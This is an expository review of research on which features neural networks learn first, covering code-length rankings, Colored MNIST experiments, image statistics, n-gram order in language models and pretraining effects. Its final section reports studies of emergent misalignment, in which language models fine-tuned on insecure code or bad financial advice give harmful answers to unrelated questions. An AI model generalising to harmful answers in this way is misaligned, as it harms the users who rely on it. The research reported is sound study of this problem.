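The consequence for the mutual information ranking is easy to derive. A model that makes the best use of a single feature F pays H(Y) − I(F;Y) bits per example. Its total is therefore

L(F) + N (H(Y) − I(F;Y)).

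When we compare two features, H(Y) cancels. The hard feature gives the shorter total once N exceeds

N* = (L(hard) − L(easy)) / (I(hard;Y) − I(easy;Y)).

In the three-bit problem, the hard feature carries 0.141 bits more information about the label than the easy one. If the hard feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it overtakes the easy one at about 7,100 examples. The number of examples needed rises quickly as the two features become closer in information. If the easy feature agreed with the label 88% of the time instead of 85%, the hard one would need about 16,600 examples to overtake it.

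As the number of examples N grows, the fixed number of bits needed to describe how to extract a feature matters less, and the ranking by total length approaches the ranking by mutual information. With very little data, the feature whose extraction takes the fewest bits to describe ranks first, provided that it saves more bits than that description uses.

The crossover at 7,100 assumes that the network must choose one feature. A network can also use both, which changes the answer. Suppose the easy feature costs 40 bits, the hard one 1,040, and a model with both 1,080. The number of bits each model saves compared with guessing is N × I − L:

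| Training examples | Easy feature only | Hard feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 350 | −509 | −399 |
| 5,000 | 1,911 | 1,615 | 2,327 |
| 20,000 | 7,763 | 9,580 | 12,547 |

The model with both features overtakes the easy one at about 3,600 examples, roughly half the earlier figure. The crossover now depends on the 0.291 bits that the hard feature adds once the easy one is known, instead of the 0.141-bit difference between their separate scores. The model that uses only the hard feature is never the best of the three, because adding the easy feature takes just 40 bits and saves more than that after about 270 examples. Since the best model with both features follows the hard one whenever they disagree, conflict probes would also show the switch at about 3,600 examples.

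This concerns the size of the training set, not time within a training run. Repeating the same 1,000 examples a hundred times doesn't increase N. Hermann and Lampinen's network largely moved from an easy feature to the XOR while training on a fixed dataset. The two-part calculation gives a single answer for that dataset, so it can at best predict which feature the network ends up relying on.

### Digits, colours and watermarks

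To test their theory, Marty and colleagues adapted Colored MNIST, keeping its task of deciding whether a digit is below 5. Each image belongs to one of two environments. In the first, green means a low digit and red a high one, and in the second the colours are reversed. Some images also have a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels along the right edge. Each environment has its own bank of random watermarks, so a network that memorises them can tell which environment a watermarked image belongs to.

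Two experiments show the opposite effects of adding data:

- In the shortcut experiment, a quarter of the images come from the second environment and there are no watermarks. Colour then predicts the label 75% of the time and carries 0.189 bits, while the digit always gives the right label and carries a full bit.
- In the watermark experiment, the environments are equally common, the label disagrees with the digit 15% of the time, and each environment has 50 watermarks. The digit carries 0.390 bits. Colour and watermark together determine the label, but neither says anything about it alone.

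The watermark experiment contains a hidden XOR, because the label depends jointly on whether the colour is green and which environment the image comes from. A ranking of single features would put the digit first and score the other two at zero. The theory predicts that a network will rely on the digit only until there is enough data to justify memorising 100 watermarks.

To estimate the complexity of each candidate model, Marty and colleagues shuffled every feature in the training data except the relevant one, so that only that feature still carried information. They then trained new networks on increasingly large samples of this data and added up the excess loss on unseen examples, as in the prequential code. For the second part of the total, they measured each model's loss on the original data. They also included partly trained models, because learning the rough shapes of digits may be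 worthwhile before learning the details is.

Separately, Marty and colleagues trained small, fully connected networks on the original data at many sample sizes until the loss stopped improving. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 units. They averaged ten runs for samples of up to 500 examples and three for larger ones. They measured reliance on a feature by shuffling it in the test images and recording how far accuracy fell. The observed switch was the sample size at which the drop for one feature overtook the drop for the other.

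In the shortcut experiment, the networks relied on colour, an unreliable feature, when data was scarce and on the digit when data was plentiful. In the watermark experiment, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate training-set sizes, and with more data the networks relied on the watermark instead, which was also unreliable. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the size of the training set can sometimes keep a network relying on the feature that still works in other settings.

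They then varied how well the features predicted the label and the number of watermarks. A noisier colour led to an earlier switch to the digit, and a larger bank of watermarks delayed the switch away from the digit, as the formula predicts. Across all settings, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. When Marty and colleagues plotted the two sizes against each other, the points also lay close to the line where they are equal. The correlation alone would not show this, since predictions that were all twice too large would correlate just as well.

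This is strong evidence that a feature's information and extraction cost together predict reliance on it, at least in this kind of network. The predictions were not circular, because the costs came from networks trained on one feature at a time, while the switches were observed in networks that had all the features.

The agreement was less exact near the switches. The theory predicts a sudden change because it compares models that each use a separate set of features, but the real networks changed gradually. Marty and colleagues suggest that networks near a switch use a mixture of both. Ignoring mixtures was also easier to justify in the two main experiments, because the model using the harder-to-extract feature eventually determines the label perfectly and the easier feature then adds nothing. The three-bit problem, where the best model needs both features, would be a harder test.

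### Cost and evidence in language models

Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to extract, because the network's weights already contain some of the structure it needs. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) had earlier tested a related idea in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They proposed that which of two features a model uses after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) depends on how easily the model can extract each feature and how many training examples separate the two.

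In their set-up, a target feature always determines the label, and a spurious feature accompanies it in most examples. Separating examples contain the spurious feature without the target. If they make up 10% of the training data and the rest is split evenly between examples with both features and examples with neither, the target carries 0.99 bits of information about the label and the spurious feature carries 0.62. With no separating examples, the two features each carry 1 bit.

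Lovering and colleagues used the prequential code to measure how hard each feature is to extract. They trained the whole model for each feature, whereas Voita and Titov trained a classifier on fixed activations. The relative extractability of the target is the spurious feature's code length divided by the target's, so larger values mean the target is easier to extract relative to the spurious feature.

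They first trained a small recurrent network from scratch on 200,000 sequences of ten symbols. The spurious feature, whether the symbol 2 appeared, took about 400 bits to extract. One target feature, whether the symbol 1 appeared, was just as simple and took 290 bits. The hardest target, whether the first and last symbols matched, took 398,000 bits. With the simple target, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples separated the two features. With the hardest target, it kept relying on the spurious feature even when such examples made up a large part of the data.

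The two-part calculation agrees with both results. The simple target takes fewer bits to extract than the spurious feature and is more informative, so it should be preferred at any data size. For the hardest target, suppose 20% of examples separate the features. Using the target instead of the spurious feature would save about 0.55 bits per label, or 110,000 bits over the training set, which is far fewer than extracting the target takes.

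The exact code lengths, however, are less trustworthy than the ordering of the features. Sending 200,000 yes/no labels with no model takes only 200,000 bits, so a code length of 398,000 bits can't be the shortest description. Lovering and colleagues explain that models trained on the small early blocks overfitted and did worse than guessing on the next block.

They then fine-tuned four pretrained language models, and a recurrent network with pretrained word vectors, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They used 20 pairs of features. In one, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether a sentence started with certain words, such as "often". For each pair, they found the smallest share of separating examples at which the model classified test sentences almost perfectly (an F-score above 0.99). The more extractable the target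 was relative to the spurious feature, the fewer separating examples the model needed:

| Model | Rank correlation between the target's relative extractability and the share of separating examples needed |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| Recurrent network with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

When the target feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, a model could learn to use the target even if no training example separated the two. Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show extractability caused these choices. Showing this would require changing a feature's extractability before fine-tuning and checking whether the model's behaviour changed with it.

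A forum post about newer models, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, describes similar contests between pairs of text properties, drawn from a set of 37 that included language, formality and harmfulness. The two properties in each pair always occurred together in the training data, so they were equally informative about the label. The experimenters trained a classifier on the model Qwen3-1.7B and tested it on texts in which the properties conflicted. They gave each property a single strength score, like a chess rating, and predicted the winner of each pair from scores fitted to all the other pairs. The property with the higher score won 92.4% of the time under fine-tuning and 96.5% of the time for linear classifiers trained on the model's activations.

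But the strengths under the two training methods were only weakly correlated, so a linear classifier on fixed activations may misjudge how hard each feature is to extract for a network that someone plans to fine-tune. For some pairs of properties, reversing which values occurred together also changed which property won, and no single score per feature can explain that. An AI system carried out much of the work. The experimenters thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong, but they put about 80% on the overall story being right.

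### Structure that has nothing to do with the label

Epiplexity measures how much structure a network learns from its data, but Finzi and colleagues state that it does not account for whether that structure is relevant to a particular task. In their experiments, it still tracked performance on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data that differs from the training data. In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) built a case where the amount of structure a network learns does not track its OOD performance.

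Li generated two sets of symbol sequences. Each sequence has a long background and a short ending whose last symbol shows whether two earlier symbols belong to the same group. Dataset A has a rich, repetitive background, but the ending follows this rule in 10% of sequences. Dataset B has a less regular background, and the ending follows the rule in 95% of sequences. Li trained a small language model on each dataset, then froze it and trained a classifier on its activations to predict the last symbol. The test sequences had altered backgrounds but followed the rule.

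The measure of learned structure was essentially the model's lowest validation loss, where a lower loss meant more structure. It ranked A above B in all three runs, but accuracy on the altered sequences was higher for B in two of them, by 25 and 47 percentage points, and slightly higher for A in the third. When Li made the endings equally informative in both datasets, the measure still ranked A well above B, but the average difference in accuracy almost disappeared.

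Three runs on one artificial task are limited evidence, and Li presents the result only as a counterexample to the strongest claims. The result is also weaker evidence about epiplexity than it might seem, because Li's measure favors predictable data whether or not there is much to learn from it. For example, a highly repetitive dataset can have a low final loss because the model learns its pattern quickly, but the area above the final loss, and therefore the estimated epiplexity, may then be small.

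The result shows why a feature ranking should be defined in terms of the label. A network trained to predict every symbol benefits from learning the background, but a classifier benefits only from what helps it predict the label. The two-part ranking avoids Li's problem as long as it counts only the bits needed to predict Y from F and the bits that doing so saves. It still predicts only which feature a network will use, not which one will keep working when the data changes. In the watermark experiment, the winning feature at large sample sizes was the one that would fail in a new environment.

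### A procedure for predicting which feature wins

Together, these results suggest a way to replace the mutual information ranking with a prediction that a researcher can test:

1. List the candidate features, including combinations that may be informative only together. In the watermark experiment, a list of single features would miss the eventual winner.

2. Estimate each candidate's information about the label on held-out data, by training a classifier on the values of that feature alone. Do the same for pairs of features, because the network may use both.

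3. Measure each candidate's extraction cost for the network in question. Make a version of the training data in which only that candidate still predicts the label. Then train copies of the network on samples that double in size, and add up the excess loss on unseen examples. Each copy should begin from the actual starting weights, which are the pretrained ones if the plan is to fine-tune, and use the planned optimiser. Because the samples double, the whole series takes only about twice as much computation as training once on the full dataset, if every copy makes the same number of passes. Decodability from the untrained network is a cheaper first guess.

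4. Compute N × I − L for each candidate and each combination, where N is the planned number of training examples. The highest value is the predicted winner. For a combination, the sum of the separate costs is a reasonable starting estimate, although it will be too high if the features share some of the computation. If two values are close, expect the network to use a mixture.

5. Train the network on the real data at several sizes on either side of the predicted switch, and use conflict probes to see which feature it follows. If the switch comes at a very different size, the list may lack a feature that the network is using, or the easier feature may be starving the harder one. Training again with the easier feature shuffled can distinguish the two. If the network then uses the harder feature at the size where step 3 found that it could learn it, the easier feature was holding it back.

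## Learning order in natural images, text and pretrained models

Nobody can list every feature of a photograph or a paragraph, or measure how much information each one carries about the label. Researchers studying learning order in real data have instead asked which statistics of the data a network uses at each point in training. Their results count against a mutual information ranking only if the network first uses a statistic that is less informative about the label than one it uses later.

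### Averages before correlations

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, propose that networks have a distributional simplicity bias, meaning that they learn to use simpler statistics of the data before more complex ones. For a class of images, the simplest statistics are the averages of its pixels, followed by the covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and then higher-order statistics, which involve three or more pixels at once.

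Each set of statistics defines a feature, which is the answer a classifier would give for an image if it knew only those statistics. The statistics aren't features themselves because they describe a whole class, not a single image.

Refinetti and colleagues analyse a single neuron trained to separate two classes. Its weights first point along the difference between the class averages, then turn towards Fisher's linear discriminant, which corrects this direction for how the inputs vary together within each class. Finally, fourth-order statistics push the weights towards the boundary that separates the classes perfectly. The boundary stays straight throughout, unlike in the shift from linear to nonlinear functions that Nakkiran and colleagues observed.

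An example shows how much the correction can matter. Suppose a label y is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the neuron receives two numbers. The first is y plus noise with variance 1. The second is the same noise plus a small error with variance 0.25.

| Rule | Accuracy | Information in its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages: use the first number | 84.1% | 0.37 bits |
| Fisher's discriminant: first number minus 0.8 times the second | 98.7% | 0.90 bits |

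Only the first number covaries with the label, so the neuron starts with the less informative rule. Whether the mutual information ranking predicts the learning order depends on which candidate features it ranks. It gets the order of the two rules wrong, but it correctly puts the first input number ahead of the second, which carries no information about the label by itself.

The image results have the same ambiguity. A classifier that uses both averages and covariances can make any prediction that one using only averages can, so the later stage is necessarily at least as informative.

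### Artificial copies of CIFAR-10

To test the idea on deep networks, Refinetti and colleagues made artificial versions of CIFAR-10 that preserve more and more of its structure. They trained an 18-layer network on each version and tested it on real images. At first, each of these networks was as accurate as one trained on the real dataset:

| Training images | What they preserve from each class | Steps before accuracy diverges |
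|---|---|---|
| Random draws from a normal distribution | averages and covariances | about 50 |
| Images from a generative adversarial network | these and some higher-order structure | about 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | more of the higher-order structure | about 2,000 |

With batches of 128 images, 50 steps cover about an eighth of the training set. The network therefore starts using more than the averages and covariances well before it has seen every image once.

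Four other kinds of network, including a vision transformer, also went through these stages. The extra structure in a dataset helps only if the network can use it. The simplest of the four, a two-layer network, eventually did better on real images after training on samples from the normal distribution than after training on the adversarial network's images.

However, two networks can reach the same accuracy by using different evidence. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) therefore reversed the design in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They trained networks on real images and tested them on altered or artificial images throughout training.

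One test gives the images of one class the statistics of another, using optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the smallest possible average change. If m_P and m_Q are the average images of the two classes, the edited version of an image x from class P is

T(x) = A(x − m_P) + m_Q,

where the matrix A converts the covariances of P into those of Q. A simpler edit changes only the distribution of each pixel. A dog with the pixel distributions of the goldfish class is still recognisably a dog, though its fur looks slightly redder.

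If a network ignored these statistics, it would assign well under 10% of the edited CIFAR-10 images to the new class. All the networks exceeded 10% by a clear margin early in training. When Belrose and colleagues edited both averages and covariances, the figure for ConvNeXt networks peaked at over 40% after 1,024 training steps. This is evidence that the networks relied on the edited statistics, because the edit leaves most of the image's other structure intact.

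The other test removes all higher-order structure. Belrose and colleagues used maximum-entropy sampling to generate images that match chosen statistics of a class but are otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked early in training on images that preserved only the distribution of each pixel, and peaked later and higher on images that also preserved the covariances. On some datasets, some networks briefly did better on images with independent random pixels than on real photographs.

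Accuracy on the artificial images later fell, often below chance. This resembles how Hermann and Lampinen's network partly abandoned its easy feature. But artificial CIFAR-10 images look nothing like aeroplanes or cats, so the drop may partly reflect how a trained network responds to unfamiliar inputs. On MNIST, where the artificial digits are easy to recognise, accuracy fell very little.

Belrose and colleagues also offer an informal explanation for the learning order. In an expansion of the loss around the average image, the contribution of statistics of order n is divided by n!, so higher orders matter little until training has adapted the network to them.

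The low-order statistics of CIFAR-10 are very probably less informative about the label than the full images. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that telling classes of natural images apart requires correlations among more than two pixels. The gap is much smaller on MNIST. On both datasets, the tests compare a set of statistics with a larger set that includes it, so they show that a network passes through less informative stages, but not that it learns the covariances before a separate, more informative feature.

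*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) finds the same order outside classification, in networks that learn to remove noise from images. These networks are trained without class labels, so information about a class can't determine their learning order.

### Amplitude before phase

Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, split an image into amplitudes and phases, neither of which contains the other. Any image is a sum of waves. A wave's amplitude is its strength, and its phase is the position of its crests. In images whose statistics are the same everywhere, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and the phases affect only higher-order correlations. People rely heavily on phase, so an image with the phases of a bird photograph and the amplitudes of a snake photograph looks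 like a noisy bird.

Ricci and colleagues trained two-layer networks to tell small patches of cotton from patches of lace. In a copy of the test set, they swapped the phases between the classes, so that each patch had the amplitude of one class and the phase of the other. Early in training, the networks did about as well on the swapped patches as on the originals, so they were using only amplitude. Later, they did worse on the swapped patches than on the originals because they had begun to use phase.

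This shows that networks use amplitude before phase, but it doesn't settle whether amplitude is less informative than phase. The later use of phase suggests that phase adds information once amplitude is known. Amplitude could still be more informative by itself, in which case the mutual information ranking would correctly predict the order.

Another experiment by Ricci and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the ranking. They made two more versions of the cotton and lace data, one with every amplitude set to 1 and one with the lace patches given the amplitudes of cotton. Amplitude alone can't distinguish the classes in either version, and the phases carry exactly the same information in both. Yet the networks began to learn much sooner when the patches had cotton's amplitudes than when all the amplitudes were equal.

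Only the cotton patches kept the amplitudes that originally went with their phases, so those amplitudes may have provided a leftover clue. But when Ricci and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on ten broad ImageNet classes, it also learned sooner with the same average amplitudes in every image than with flattened amplitudes. Because every image shared those average amplitudes, they could not have provided a clue.

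Their theory explains the difference by how weak the training signal is at the start. Suppose an input has N numbers, and the classes differ only in the phase of one wave. A neuron with random weights initially overlaps with the relevant directions by about 1/√N. If all the waves are equally strong, the loss depends on the fourth power of this overlap, which is about 1/N². This signal is so weak that SGD needs at least on the order of N³ steps, or about 17 million for a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, ignoring constant factors.

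In natural images, a few slow waves are much stronger than the rest. If the relevant wave is one of them, the signal is multiplied by the square of that wave's variance, so a variance of about √N raises the signal from 1/N² to 1/N. Ricci and colleagues conjecture that the number of steps then falls to roughly N, up to logarithmic factors. They derive this from a simplified model and have not fully proved it.

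In a simulation of this model, the neuron first picked up all the strong waves, including several that were the same in both classes and so carried no information about the label. These entered the network's weights almost as soon as the informative wave did, and the neuron dropped them later.

### Texture and shape

Ricci and colleagues cite older work by Geirhos and colleagues showing that, after training on ImageNet, convolutional networks, unlike people, are strongly biased towards recognising textures rather than shapes.

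For most ImageNet objects, texture and shape both help identify the class, and a network's bias toward texture doesn't show which is more informative. The bias alone therefore doesn't establish the common claim that the network uses the easier feature instead of the better one. The bias also isn't universal, since Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured shape when shape and texture always occurred in fixed pairs.

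The amplitude results suggest that some textures may be easy to learn partly because amplitudes capture some of what distinguishes them. But these results don't explain the texture bias, since textures such as cotton and lace also differ in phase.

### Short contexts before long ones

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it, so the next token is the label. An n-gram is a run of n tokens. A unigram model uses only the frequency of each token, and a bigram model also uses the previous token. Belrose and colleagues prove that n-gram frequencies play the same role for text as averages, covariances and higher-order statistics do for images.

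They tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and public checkpoints. They generated random text from unigram and bigram models of Pythia's training data, then measured each checkpoint's loss on it. The loss on unigram text reached its first low point before the loss on bigram text did, and both low points fell between about 64 and 256 training steps. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000, as the models' predictions came to depend on structure that the random text lacked.

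The losses then fell again, often below the first low point. The models had apparently learned to infer from the earlier part of a passage what kind of random text they were reading. Dating the unigram stage by the lowest loss of the whole run would therefore place it near the end of training instead of the beginning.

The learning order doesn't seem to depend much on architecture. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 checkpoints from three architectures. In all three, the models' predictions followed n-gram probabilities for increasing n as training went on. Word frequency, n-gram probability and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context together explained up to 98% of the variation in these predictions.

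*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) extends this to much longer contexts. For each token in a text, it finds the shortest context that recovers 90% of the model's full predictive performance. Models first learned the tokens that needed only short contexts, and the average learning time increased with the context needed, up to contexts of more than 256 tokens.

### How much information each context carries

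Text makes the information easier to calculate. For three successive tokens a, b and c, the logarithm of the trigram probability splits into three parts:

log p(c | a, b) = log p(c) + PMI(c; b) + PMI(c; a | b).

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more likely one token becomes given another. Averaged over all text, the second part is the mutual information between neighbouring tokens, and the third is the conditional mutual information that the earlier token adds.

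According to Belrose and colleagues, the unigram distribution of Pythia's training data has an entropy of 2.89 bits per byte, and the bigram distribution 2.04. Knowing the previous token therefore reduces the entropy by about 0.85 bits per byte. The unigram stage comes first in training, even though a unigram model uses no information from the input and has learned only how common each label is.

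A longer context always carries at least as much information about the next token as the shorter context it contains. A mutual information ranking of whole contexts therefore puts the longest first, but language models learn n-grams in the opposite order, from short to long. Ranking single positions instead probably matches the learning order much better, because the previous token is usually more informative than one ten places back.

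A classifier used to measure these stages from a network's activations can partly predict bigram probabilities from token frequencies alone, because these probabilities include log p(c). *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points this out and therefore measures the PMI terms separately. Otherwise, a researcher might conclude that a model had learned which tokens follow each other when it had learned only their frequencies.

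Statistics of short contexts also take less data to learn. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a unigram model has 50,000 frequencies to learn, but there are 2.5 billion possible pairs. Most pairs are rare or never occur, which leaves little data for each.

*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training, suggests instead that networks may simply favour frequent patterns, and that simple patterns are common in natural data. If so, learning order would be closer to a mutual information ranking than it seems, because mutual information also depends on frequency. A yes/no feature present at one position in 1,000 carries at most about 0.011 bits on average, however well it predicts the token there. Separating the effects of frequency and simplicity would require making a complex pattern common and a simple one rare.

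### The order in which language models acquire skills

A skill, such as translating a word, depends on many features at once. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 small tasks through the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Of these tasks, 53 were simple, such as changing a verb to its "-ing" form, and 38 chained simple tasks together, such as changing the verb and then putting it in capitals.

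A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where a model's accuracy on it passed a fixed threshold. Models learned copying first, followed by simple string operations, changes of word form, translation, and finally harder and multi-step tasks. At a threshold of 80%, the rank correlation between two models' learning orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81.

The agreement depends partly on how learning is measured. The correlations dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached a set share of its own best score. They suggest that a weak model can reach such a threshold without being able to do the task. They also placed all the tasks that a model never learned together at the end of the order, so some of the agreement reflects which tasks were too hard rather than the order in which models learned the others.

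In 54 of 76 cases, a chained task passed the threshold no earlier than either of its parts, as one would expect from the theory of staircase functions. In 19 cases it passed before one of its parts, and in three it passed before both. All three involved picking out the first letter of a word.

Liu and colleagues didn't measure how much information each skill provides about the next token, so their results don't directly test the mutual information ranking. But two models trained on very different mixtures, one mostly of natural language and one with a strong focus on code, learned the skills in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.87. A skill such as translation should differ a good deal between these mixtures in how much it helps predict the next token. The similar order therefore suggests that difficulty matters more than information, at least for these tasks.

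### What pretraining changes

A mutual information ranking computed from the fine-tuning data doesn't account for what a model has already learned in pretraining, because the ranking would be the same for an untrained network.

In the three-bit problem, the hard feature took 1,000 more bits to describe than the easy one and overtook it at about 7,100 examples. If pretraining has already taught the network to compute most of the XOR, so that the difference is only 100 bits, the hard feature overtakes the easy one at about 710 examples, even though the information in the fine-tuning data is the same. Lovering and colleagues' experiments with grammatical features, described earlier, fit this account.

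Pretraining doesn't necessarily change the order in which a network learns. Refinetti and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with an 18-layer network pretrained on ImageNet. It learned faster and became more accurate, but it still used averages and covariances before higher-order statistics. This suggests that the order isn't merely a product of random initial weights.

The starting weights matter most when two features are equally informative about the label in the fine-tuning data. Which one the model learns then depends only on how easily it can extract each, and more data of the same kind won't make either more informative than the other.

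### Narrow training data and broad misalignment

Emergent misalignment is an example of this. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a safety-trained language model to write insecure code could also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Other researchers later produced the same effect with other narrow datasets, such as risky financial advice.

A model trained on a dataset of bad financial advice could learn at least two behaviors that fit every training example. The narrow one is to give bad advice only about money, and the general one is to give bad advice about everything.

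Mutual information can't distinguish the narrow reading from the broad one. If every question in the dataset is about finance and every answer is harmful, neither topic nor harmfulness varies. Both have zero entropy, so the topic carries zero bits of information about whether an answer should be harmful. If half of the dataset instead consisted of questions on other topics with good answers, the topic would carry one bit, and only the narrow reading would fit.

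*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, as judged by its efficiency and stability. In the terms used here, the general solution would have the lower extraction cost for a pretrained model.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, using several schedules of rising and falling learning rates. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss and a better alignment score on general questions. The largest gap between such runs shrank as they tested the models on more answers, which suggests that the gaps were mostly noise.

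This is limited evidence that the narrow solution is hard to reach. Zhang and colleagues changed only the schedule, and acknowledge that all the runs may have reached the same solution. Directly penalising changes in the model's behaviour on other topics would be a stronger test.

### Objections to the two-readings account

Some of the effect may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from how the model interprets the harmful examples. Fine-tuning can overwrite earlier safety training, so a model may become less safe even when its new training data is good. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but the upvoted ones still caused some.

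*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the effect is. A few aligned examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this came from differences in response length, a further feature of the training data that nobody had listed. When the experimenters equalized the lengths without changing the content, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

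The measurements are also in dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalisation as contested. It cites evidence that the measured amount of misalignment changes substantially when researchers rescore the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual score doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper's benchmark therefore pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one and reports capability and coherence separately.

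There is nevertheless some direct evidence that the starting weights matter. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how harmless its answers to individual questions would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. But the starting weights don't determine everything, because fine-tuning the same model on different narrow datasets produced noticeably different scores on the same questions.
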